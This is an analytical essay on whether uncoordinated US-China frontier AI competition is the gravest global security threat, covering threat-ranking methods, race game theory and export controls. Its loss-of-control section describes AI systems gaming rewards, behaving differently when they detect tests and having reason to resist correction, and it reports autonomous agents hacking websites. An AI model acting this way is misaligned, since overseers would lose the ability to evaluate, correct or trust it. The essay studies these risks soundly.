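# Uncoordinated frontier AI development between major powers as a global security risk

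## The claim and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Today's systems write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Both governments treat the technology as a source of national power, and they have agreed on very little about how anyone may build or use it. Some analysts conclude that this uncoordinated development is one of the gravest threats to global security, perhaps the gravest. They argue that an accident or abuse could reach every country and set off further crises in finance, in cyberspace or between armies, and that the danger grows as long as common rules are missing.

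### The argument in five premises

The most compact version of this view comes from Trevor Willis (2026), in *Primary Threat to Global Security*, a short essay from early March 2026. It comes down to five premises:

1. A primary threat to global security is global in scope, spreads into other domains (economic, military, political) and grows worse with delay.
2. The United States and China are competing at the frontier of AI.
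3. They have no shared rules for building or using the most powerful systems.
4. Competition of this kind meets all three criteria.
5. The danger lies in the missing rules more than in the technology.

Willis writes as a lone analyst, names no institution and reports no research, so the essay's case rests entirely on its reasoning. The premises do not quite support the conclusion. A pandemic also crosses borders, damages economies and gets worse when the response is delayed, so Premise 1 identifies a class of threats without showing which is the worst. Moving from "a primary threat" to "the primary threat" requires a comparison, which Willis does not make.

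Premise 5 is also unclear. Willis writes that the danger "is not AI itself" but the combination of very powerful technology and a "governance vacuum". If the combination causes the harm, removing either half would help, and which half matters more remains an open question. Premise 3 is slightly out of date because, since March, the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their presidents have reached an unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions.

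Better-placed authors accept parts of the argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, war, and humans losing control of AI altogether. This strongly supports premise 4, with two reservations. They doubt that China is racing at present, and they write mostly about systems beyond today's frontier. These are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and the superintelligence that might follow it. Their case applies to frontier AI only to the extent that frontier AI is on the way to such systems.

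*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the widest backing, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, including China. The report finds that the pace of development can push developers to put speed before risk management and leave institutions too little time to build their capacity to govern. It does not recommend policies or rank threats. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, comes closest to premise 5. It argues that every major player professes support for "responsible AI", but that the picture of an arms race gives each of them a reason to put off concrete limits.

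"How global threats are ranked" tests premise 1, "Whether the United States and China are racing" tests premise 2, and "What rules the two powers share" tests premise 3. Premise 4 takes several sections. "How competition can make AI less safe" examines the mechanism behind it, and each of the three criteria then has its own section: "Whether the harm would be global", "Whether the danger spreads into war and other crises" and "Whether delay makes the danger worse". "How the threat compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change" makes the comparison that Willis leaves out. "Whether missing rules matter more than capability" covers premise 5, and "What the evidence supports" combines the results.

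### Frontier AI, its builders and their chips

Older software mostly did one job, following instructions that programmers wrote. The makers of a general-purpose system instead build a large network of simple processing units, feed it enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and use an algorithm to adjust the strength of the connections between units whenever the network makes a mistake. The resulting connection strengths, called weights, can be stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy and the computers to run it can use the model.

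Few organisations can afford to produce such a file. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, on evidence up to December 2025. The builders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent in China. These are companies rather than state laboratories, but both governments influence them. US officials decide which chips American firms may sell abroad, and federal agencies are customers that a firm can lose, as Anthropic did in February 2026. For China, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the state-owned Bank of China and official warnings to the heads of AI firms to stay away from the United States.

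Firms need computing power both to train a model and to run it. The second use has become more important, as much of the improvement during 2025 came from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. The chips that supply this power are hard to make, and a large share of the advanced ones come from Taiwan, whose disputed status was already a possible cause of war between the two powers.

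Governments can count and withhold chips more easily than ideas. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers could obtain under a US export licence in late November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, and the US Commerce Department had added limits on access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Those limits address the possibility that a company unable to buy a chip could rent time on one instead.

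Chips also affect whether shared rules are possible. Willis doubts that the lessons of nuclear arms control apply to software that states can copy and conceal. This is right for model weights, but large data centres are much harder to conceal, and for now frontier developers need them. Rendall and colleagues expect this advantage to fade, because better algorithms should eventually allow even superintelligence to run on widely accessible hardware.

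### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, the system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and hackers, some linked to states, use it in attacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The user can also be a government or a faction within one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among its catastrophic risks that whoever controls AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. Catastrophic risks here are events that kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm.

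Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen without an ill-intentioned user. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international report's strict definition, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Developers could lose control of an AI system partly because of how they train it. They reward a model for behaviour that looks right, but the reward may not capture what they meant, so a capable system can find ways to earn it that nobody intended. Even when the behaviour is right, training does not show why, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. Tests are less informative than they once were, since recent models can often detect them and sometimes behave differently as a result.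 There is also a strategic argument, which Rendall and colleagues compare to realist theories of why states seek power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a system with badly specified goals would have a reason to resist correction, even without malice or consciousness.

This remains partly conjecture. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that in 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. That is a failure of control in the everyday sense, but it does not meet the definition above because nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to shut its agents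 down. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none, and Rendall and colleagues quote her with approval.

A model that reliably does what its operator intends solves one of these problems but leaves the other unchanged, or makes it worse if the operator is an aggressor.

### The security dilemma

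A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state takes its own precautions, the first sees them as a threat, and both can end up worse off even though neither meant to attack. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950.

A mild case occurred in November 2026, when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and economic coercion, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's name for AI since September. The State Department had earlier said the underlying initiative was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers that could exert pressure, not to isolate any country. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson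 Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groupings. Both governments may well have been sincere.

AI makes such misreadings more likely. Rivals can't count each other's AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and tests of those capabilities are often inaccurate, so each side has to guess at the other's strength. The stakes may also look enormous. People who favour racing to AGI usually believe it would give one side a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of everyone else.

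Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game in which each of two states either races to AGI or holds back. The scores rank the outcomes for one of the states but don't measure how much better one outcome is than another.

| Outcome | Score according to advocates of racing | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
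| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 |

With the advocates' scores, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 2, when restraint would have given each of them 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the scores. The score for each state when both race falls to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for both. The score for racing alone falls to 3, because they doubt that the leader could dominate its rivals, who can steal the weights, sabotage the project, or follow closely enough that no single step ahead is decisive. If both states hold back, neither now gains by breaking away, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

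The result is weaker than it sounds, because on the revised scores a state still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 against 3), and it still gains by racing if the rival races (1 against 0). A nervous government would therefore race. The revision turns a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a security dilemma, in which restraint lasts as long as each side trusts the other to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race if it were certain that its opponent would. They reply that no such certainty exists, and that a state which starts racing makes its opponent more likely to follow.

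### Competition, race and lack of coordination

Writers on AI often conflate competition, racing, and lack of coordination. Two powers compete when each wants to be ahead. They race when each develops AI faster, or with less caution, because it expects the other to do so. Their development is uncoordinated when no shared rules limit what each may do. Shared rules are any commitments on building or using frontier AI that both powers accept, whether binding or not.

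Competition between countries is ordinary and does not by itself amount to a race. Countries compete for economic growth, for example, under trade rules that most of them accept, but as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, there is no GDP race because there is no finish line.

A race always involves a rival, real or imagined, but it can take place under agreed rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers, but they kept racing to fit more warheads to each missile.

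Common rules can also be missing when nobody is competing. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Two of these teams might never have heard of each other, but without common rules, the least cautious team can still determine the outcome for everyone. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

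Few people seriously dispute that the United States and China compete. After the presidents' meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed that safeguards on military AI would not keep either country from pursuing a technological advantage, so the two would coordinate a little while still competing. It is less clear that they are racing. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the existing race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States, and the contest between nations began as a story told in the West. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also saw no race between states in 2025, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their weights for anyone to download. However, they count a state as racing to AGI only if the wish to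 get there first is the main motive for its actions on frontier AI. A government that doesn't meet this strict test could still cut corners because it fears a rival.

If the doubters are right, premise 2 holds only in its weaker form, as competition. Part of the larger claim still holds, because uncoordinated development requires only several developers and no common limits. But the claim could no longer include the step in which each power's speeding up leads the other to do the same.

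## How global threats are ranked

Willis counts a threat as primary if it reaches the whole world, spreads into other domains and gets worse with delay. Philosophers and governments that rank threats mostly use other measures, so two people can agree on every fact about a danger and still rank it differently.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | What it measures | A possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many people and countries a harm reaches | Share of the world's population |
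| Severity | How badly the harm affects those it reaches | Deaths per thousand people affected |
| Probability | How likely the harm is within a stated period | Per cent per year |
| Cascading effects | How much harm follows in other domains | Total harm divided by direct harm |
| Urgency | How much the expected harm grows for each unit of time that people delay action | Expected deaths added per year of delay |
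| Tractability | How far action would help | Expected deaths prevented per billion dollars |

Scope and severity together determine the size of a harm. Multiplying size by probability gives the expected harm, which is the average loss if the same gamble were repeated many times. A 1% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

Cascading effects partly overlap with size. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the example of a national power cut, which would quickly bring down water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. If an estimate of the deaths already includes people who die because the water stops, extra points for cascading would count those people twice. The criterion is still useful as a reminder to include indirect harm, which is easy to forget.

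A problem can be urgent in two ways. First, delaying a helpful action leaves people exposed to the danger for longer. If the risk is steady, waiting a year adds one year's worth of avoidable harm. Second, delay can do more harm than that, either because the yearly risk is rising or because the remedy works less well the later it comes. Willis must mean the second kind of urgency, since the first applies to any danger that anyone could reduce.

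A severe threat can still be a poor place to spend money if it is not tractable, meaning that little can be done about it. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* pairs an assessment of risks with a separate assessment of the country's ability to manage them. It compares the first to seeing a deer on the road and the second to knowing how to steer and brake.

### Bostrom's scheme

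*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes the seriousness of a risk by its scope, severity and probability. Scope ranges from personal and local through global to "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or nearly all future generations). Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

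Existential risks are those in this grid whose harm is both crushing and pan-generational. Extinction is the obvious case, but Bostrom also includes futures in which people survive but permanently fail to achieve what they could have, such as under a stable world regime that blocks further technological change.

Bostrom sets existential risks apart because of the people who would never live. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger gap between the last two than between the first two, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for that long, at least 10^16 lives of normal length are at stake. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of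 a percentage point, or one part in 10^8, would then be worth at least a hundred million lives.

This arithmetic assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom presents both assumptions as simplifications. He concludes that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but calls this a rule of thumb at best. Someone who gives future people less weight can accept all his probabilities and still rank the threats differently, as a government answerable to living voters often will.

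The category's boundaries are also unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or lost expected value. Suppose one state used AI to gain lasting control of the world, and recovery remained possible but very unlikely. Humanity would have kept its potential but lost most of the value it could expect, so this outcome would be an existential catastrophe only under the second definition.

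Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the confidence a reasonable observer should have given the available evidence. A cave is unsafe in this sense if you can't tell whether it holds a hungry lion, even if it turns out to be empty. This approach suits AI better than counting past events, since there have been no AI catastrophes to count.

A risk assessment may itself be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a fatal flaw, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1%. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Confident assurances that a new technology is almost perfectly safe therefore deserve some skepticism, as do confident predictions of doom, because the same doubt lowers a probability near 100%.

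### The UK's risk register

Governments need lists that emergency planners can use. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios separately.

For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. This prevents them from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood bands below are current, and the examples of impact come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

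| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years for malicious acts, because attackers' plans change faster than natural hazards. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. Both scales are roughly logarithmic, so a scenario one step higher in likelihood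 is about five times as likely. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

The method is better suited to ranking national emergencies than global threats. The top score for deaths starts just above 1,000, so an event that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same score on that measure as one that killed 20 million. Officials also count mainly domestic harm, even when the event happens abroad. This helps to explain why a nuclear exchange that doesn't involve the UK or its allies scores 4 for impact, one step below a failure of the water supply. The method also leaves out unlikely extremes, such as human extinction. These may be of little use to a planner who has to find hospital beds and water tankers, but they are the cases that matter most to Bostrom.

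AI has no separate entry on the UK Government's risk grid. The government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks but does not score their probability, on the grounds that such scoring works poorly for systemic, lasting problems. The grid therefore does not show whether British officials rate AI above or below a pandemic.

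### How the choice of criterion decides the ranking

In a hypothetical example, a budget could go to any one of three threats. It would reduce the risk from the first by 50%, from the second by 5% and from the third by 10%.

| Threat | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths the budget would prevent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 80 million | 800,000 | 400,000 |
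| B | 0.1% | 4 billion | 4 million | 200,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 8 billion (everyone) | 800,000 | 80,000 |

Threat A is the most likely, and B has the highest expected deaths. A also ranks first if the only decision is how to spend the budget, because it is much easier to reduce. C leads on none of these measures, but it would also prevent all future lives. If there would be 10^16 of these lives, Bostrom's figure, the expected loss from C is 10^12 lives a year, and C ranks far above the others.

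The British method would rank A highest. The three threats have about a 4.9%, 0.5% and 0.05% chance of occurring over five years, so they would score 3, 2 and 1 for likelihood. All three would get the top score for deaths if Britain suffered anything close to its share of them.

The most alarming claims about AI describe enormous harm with a probability that nobody can measure well. A critic who ranks threats by likelihood and a supporter who ranks them by expected deaths may therefore rank AI differently while agreeing on the facts. Surveys such as the World Economic Forum's also require a choice about whose judgement to count.

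### Testing scope, cascades and urgency

Willis's three criteria leave out probability and tractability. They also leave out severity, because a harm can affect everyone without hurting anyone very much.

A large asteroid strike would be global, and damage to harvests and infrastructure would affect every other part of life. Its urgency depends on what astronomers have found. If they knew of an asteroid on a collision course, delay would be disastrous, because deflecting it late takes a much larger push than deflecting it years in advance. If they know of none, the danger next year is about the same as this year. Bostrom judges the chance of extinction from such natural causes within a century to be extremely small. A test that leaves out probability may therefore give a top rank to a danger that will almost certainly not occur in anyone's lifetime.

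A financial crisis easily qualifies as a global threat. The 2008 crisis began in American mortgage lending, cost people their jobs on several continents, and strained public budgets and politics. Financial crises can also be urgent, since delay makes a bank run worse by the hour. Yet such a crisis is endurable on Bostrom's scale, and it would be odd to call it a primary threat to global security in the same sense as a war that could kill billions.

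A large nuclear war would have global effects and would spread into almost every domain. But if the yearly chance of such a war is steady, delaying disarmament by a year adds a year of exposure without making the problem harder to solve. Nuclear war then fails the third test, urgency, on the demanding reading, while the financial crisis passes all three tests. Few people would accept that result. Willis could avoid it by adopting the looser reading, under which any extra exposure counts, or by arguing that growing arsenals are making the risk worse. Under the looser reading, however, every danger that someone could reduce would count as urgent.

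Meeting the three criteria isn't enough to make a threat primary, and it may not be necessary. They are more useful as reasons to revise an estimate of the threat. Cascades suggest that a count of direct harm is too low, and urgency is a reason to act on one problem before another of similar size. Ranking threats still requires estimating how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much anyone could do about it.

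### What kind of thing a race is

An asteroid impact, a pandemic and a nuclear exchange are hazards, meaning events or processes that do harm directly. A race between two countries to build AI can do harm only indirectly, by making something else more likely or worse, such as a war, an engineered disease or the loss of control over an AI system.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls conditions like this existential risk factors. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on his book, defines one as a factor that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. The factor need not be able to cause the catastrophe itself. Its opposite, a security factor, lowers the probability.

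The contribution of a risk factor is the difference between two probabilities:

contribution of F = Pr(X | F as it is) − Pr(X | F at its lowest achievable level)

Here X is the catastrophe, F is the factor, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 6% with the race and 2% with shared rules. The race then accounts for four of the six percentage points, and the other two would remain even if the powers cooperated. The same method applies to smaller catastrophes.

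The result depends on the second probability, which describes a hypothetical world. The example also combines two changes, adding rules and removing the race. If the two powers accepted some rules but kept racing within them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles after 1972, the chance might fall only to 4%. The difference could also be negative. Someone who believes that China would break any agreement while the United States kept it may expect shared rules to raise the danger, and would then count the rules themselves as the risk factor.

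In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories describe the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks for the causes of accidents and misuse in the incentives and circumstances that shape people's choices.

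The railways of 1914 are one example of a technology that may have contributed to war while working as intended and without being misused. According to a prominent but disputed account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The same could happen with AI if it made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. A government afraid of losing its weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

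Surroundings also influence technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project, and better vision would not have removed that pressure.

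Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest testing whether a problem is structural by imagining that one person or organisation behaves better and asking whether the risk would fall. If a careful director replaced the most reckless one in the AI industry, but a rival firm then became just as reckless, little would have changed. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the underlying conditions, but no institution has comparable authority over the United States and China.

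Structural risks therefore overlap with accidents and misuse rather than forming a third type of disaster. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes this overlap explicit and warns that a category reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. In the discussion below *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter points out that negligence falls between accident and misuse, and another, Rohin Shah, remarks that "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A structural explanation shouldn't excuse a firm that skips a safety test under pressure from a competitor.

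Intelligence analysts use "threat" more narrowly than Willis does. For them a threat combines intent and capability, so someone wants to do harm and has the means. Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) places this notion within a larger formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here, "threat" covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. "Vulnerability" means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and "consequence" means the harm that follows. An AI race cannot be a threat under this definition because it has no intentions. Each government may still see the other as a threat, as in any security dilemma.

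A race could still increase all three terms by giving attackers better tools, putting poorly tested systems into power grids and armies, and leaving people less time to respond when something fails. If it raised each term by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375). A risk factor that does no direct harm can therefore account for much of the danger if it affects enough hazards at once.

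The intelligence vocabulary of threats and vulnerabilities fits less well if people lose control of an AI system. The Federation of American Scientists notes that weak oversight, normally a vulnerability, could then produce a system that is itself a threat. Even then, the threat would be the system, and the race would be one reason it escaped oversight.

### Double counting

Problems arise when a ranking includes both a risk factor and the hazards it contributes to. The table below splits the invented 6% from earlier among three hazards, assuming for simplicity that at most one of them occurs.

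| Catastrophe | Chance with the race | Chance with shared rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| War between the powers | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Total | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

A list of the gravest threats might now rank the AI race first at 4%, followed by loss of control at 3%, engineered pandemic at 2% and war at 1%. These entries add up to 10%, but the total chance of catastrophe is only 6%. The sum is four points too high because the race adds to the risk through the other three hazards, so its contribution appears both under "race" and under those hazards.

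Such a list also favours broad causes, and almost anything can rank first if it is described broadly enough. The AI race leads because part of the risk from every other entry counts towards it. Even more would count towards "hostility between great powers", which also contributes to wars that have nothing to do with AI, and "human error" might rank above both.

Rankings of global threats should still account for risk factors. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that concentrating on hazards, the discrete causes of existential risk, is too narrow and can limit the policies people consider. For example, a ministry that studied only pandemics and wars might never ask why both were becoming more likely at the same time.

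British officials partly solve the problem by listing chronic risks separately and leaving them off the grid. Whoever assesses an acute risk, such as a cyberattack, must show how AI and other chronic risks interact with it and make it worse. If the assessor does this well, the effect of AI is counted once, in the score for the event that does the damage. But AI itself never receives a rank, so the grid can't show whether reducing the risk from AI would do more good than preparing for any single event.

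A second list, for risk factors only, would rank the race against similar conditions, such as weak public health systems or hostility between great powers. Its entries still couldn't be added together. Suppose a breakthrough in controlling AI systems would cut the invented 6% to 1%, even with the race going on. The lack of that breakthrough then contributes five percentage points and the race contributes four, which makes nine, more than the total of six. Both figures are correct, because the breakthrough and an end to the race would prevent many of the same disasters. Hostility and the race also overlap, since hostility helps cause the race.

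Ranking actions is safer. For each action, an analyst can estimate how much the total risk would fall if governments took it and changed nothing else, and how much effort it would take. Willis's claim then becomes that, for the same effort, agreeing on shared rules for frontier AI would reduce the danger to the world more than anything else the United States and China could do. This version is more precise and easier to dispute. It depends on how tractable the problem is as well as how dangerous, so it could be false even if the race were the largest risk factor.

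## Whether the United States and China are racing

Journalists routinely call the AI competition between the two powers a race. In September 2026, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* described both countries as racing to develop stronger models while voicing concern about them. In everyday use, "race" means that both are moving fast and each would like to be ahead, which few people dispute. The argument about global security requires a stronger meaning, because the danger in that argument comes from each side's effect on the other.

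### A test for a race

A race, as defined earlier, depends on how each side responds to the other, so one test is whether each would act differently without its rival. Suppose Washington knew that China would build nothing beyond today's models for the next five years. Would American firms slow down, or would the government impose stricter safety rules? The same question applies to Beijing. If both sides would change course, they are racing. If only one would, it is responding to a rival that is not responding to it. If neither would, each has its own reasons for speed, such as profit or economic growth.

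No experiment can test whether the two countries are racing, so the evidence has to come from the reasons people give for their decisions, the policies they change after a rival's move, and what they give up to stay ahead. A small gap between the two countries' AI capabilities is weak evidence of a race, since two firms can sell equally good products without either paying attention to the other.

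Imitation makes racing harder to identify. A Chinese firm that learns from American models would slow down if new ones stopped appearing, but only because it would have less to learn from, whereas racing requires a side to act on what it expects the other to do.

### Washington and the American firms

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this as a sign that the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States. The commission can only make recommendations, but members of the government now talk in much the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away,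 "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*). President Trump said the same month that the winner of the AI race would gain a decisive global advantage (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). At a summit in Manila on 17 November, he told Southeast Asian leaders that the United States was ahead of everyone "by a lot" and would stay there (Head Topics, 2026, *Trump Touts US Lead in Super Intelligence at ASEAN-US Summit in Manila*).

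Such statements show a wish to win, but they are weaker evidence of what drives policy because they also serve domestic purposes. ChinaTechNews notes that Trump has aimed his warnings about China largely at Americans who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down.

There is more direct evidence about caution. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That is the kind of response the test is meant to detect. Yet he might oppose guardrails even if China were not a competitor. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", citing the technology's enormous potential (*Trump Claims US Leads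 In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because if they slowed more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. How much slowing he would accept therefore depends on what he expects China to do. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If they would always want a larger lead, Amodei's argument never allows much slowing.

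American firms would probably compete hard even without China, because their nearest rivals are one another. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that these firms have invoked Chinese competition while developing AI rapidly, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations at the time. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents with AI systems, but that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed willing to pursue one.

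### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A country could do this without racing, because export controls slow its rival without speeding up its own development. But the controls do show how much the United States will pay to stay ahead. In his 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy writer who opposes the controls, puts their cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars.

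The US government has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see this repeated loosening as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

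A month later the government tightened the controls again with a rule on rented computing power, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Commerce Department to issue, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as evidence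 of a split inside the government.

Chinese buyers can still obtain the H200 with a licence after the new rule. This seems inconsistent with Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A government that fully believed this claim would have little reason to sell China any advanced chips, unless it thought sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

In chips, the U.S. and Chinese governments are largely responding to each other. China has clearly reacted to U.S. export controls. Beijing banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei set out to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

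### Beijing and the Chinese firms

Chinese leaders talk about AI differently from American ones. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he offered to help developing countries build their own capacity. The speech is limited evidence of his aims, because China is in second place and gains from persuading the United States to share.

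China's policy documents set ambitious goals for AI, mostly for innovation and adoption. The 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are chiefly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Neither makes superintelligence the goal. Chatham House distinguishes between races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and judges China better placed in the last two. A government can therefore try hard to lead in AI without trying to be first to AGI.

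Some Chinese firms do aim at AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* records that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But this doesn't show that Alibaba sets its pace out of fear of American firms, or that the Chinese state shares the aim. Triolo goes further and writes that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. This matters less than he suggests, because a state could put a general-purpose model built for customers to military use.

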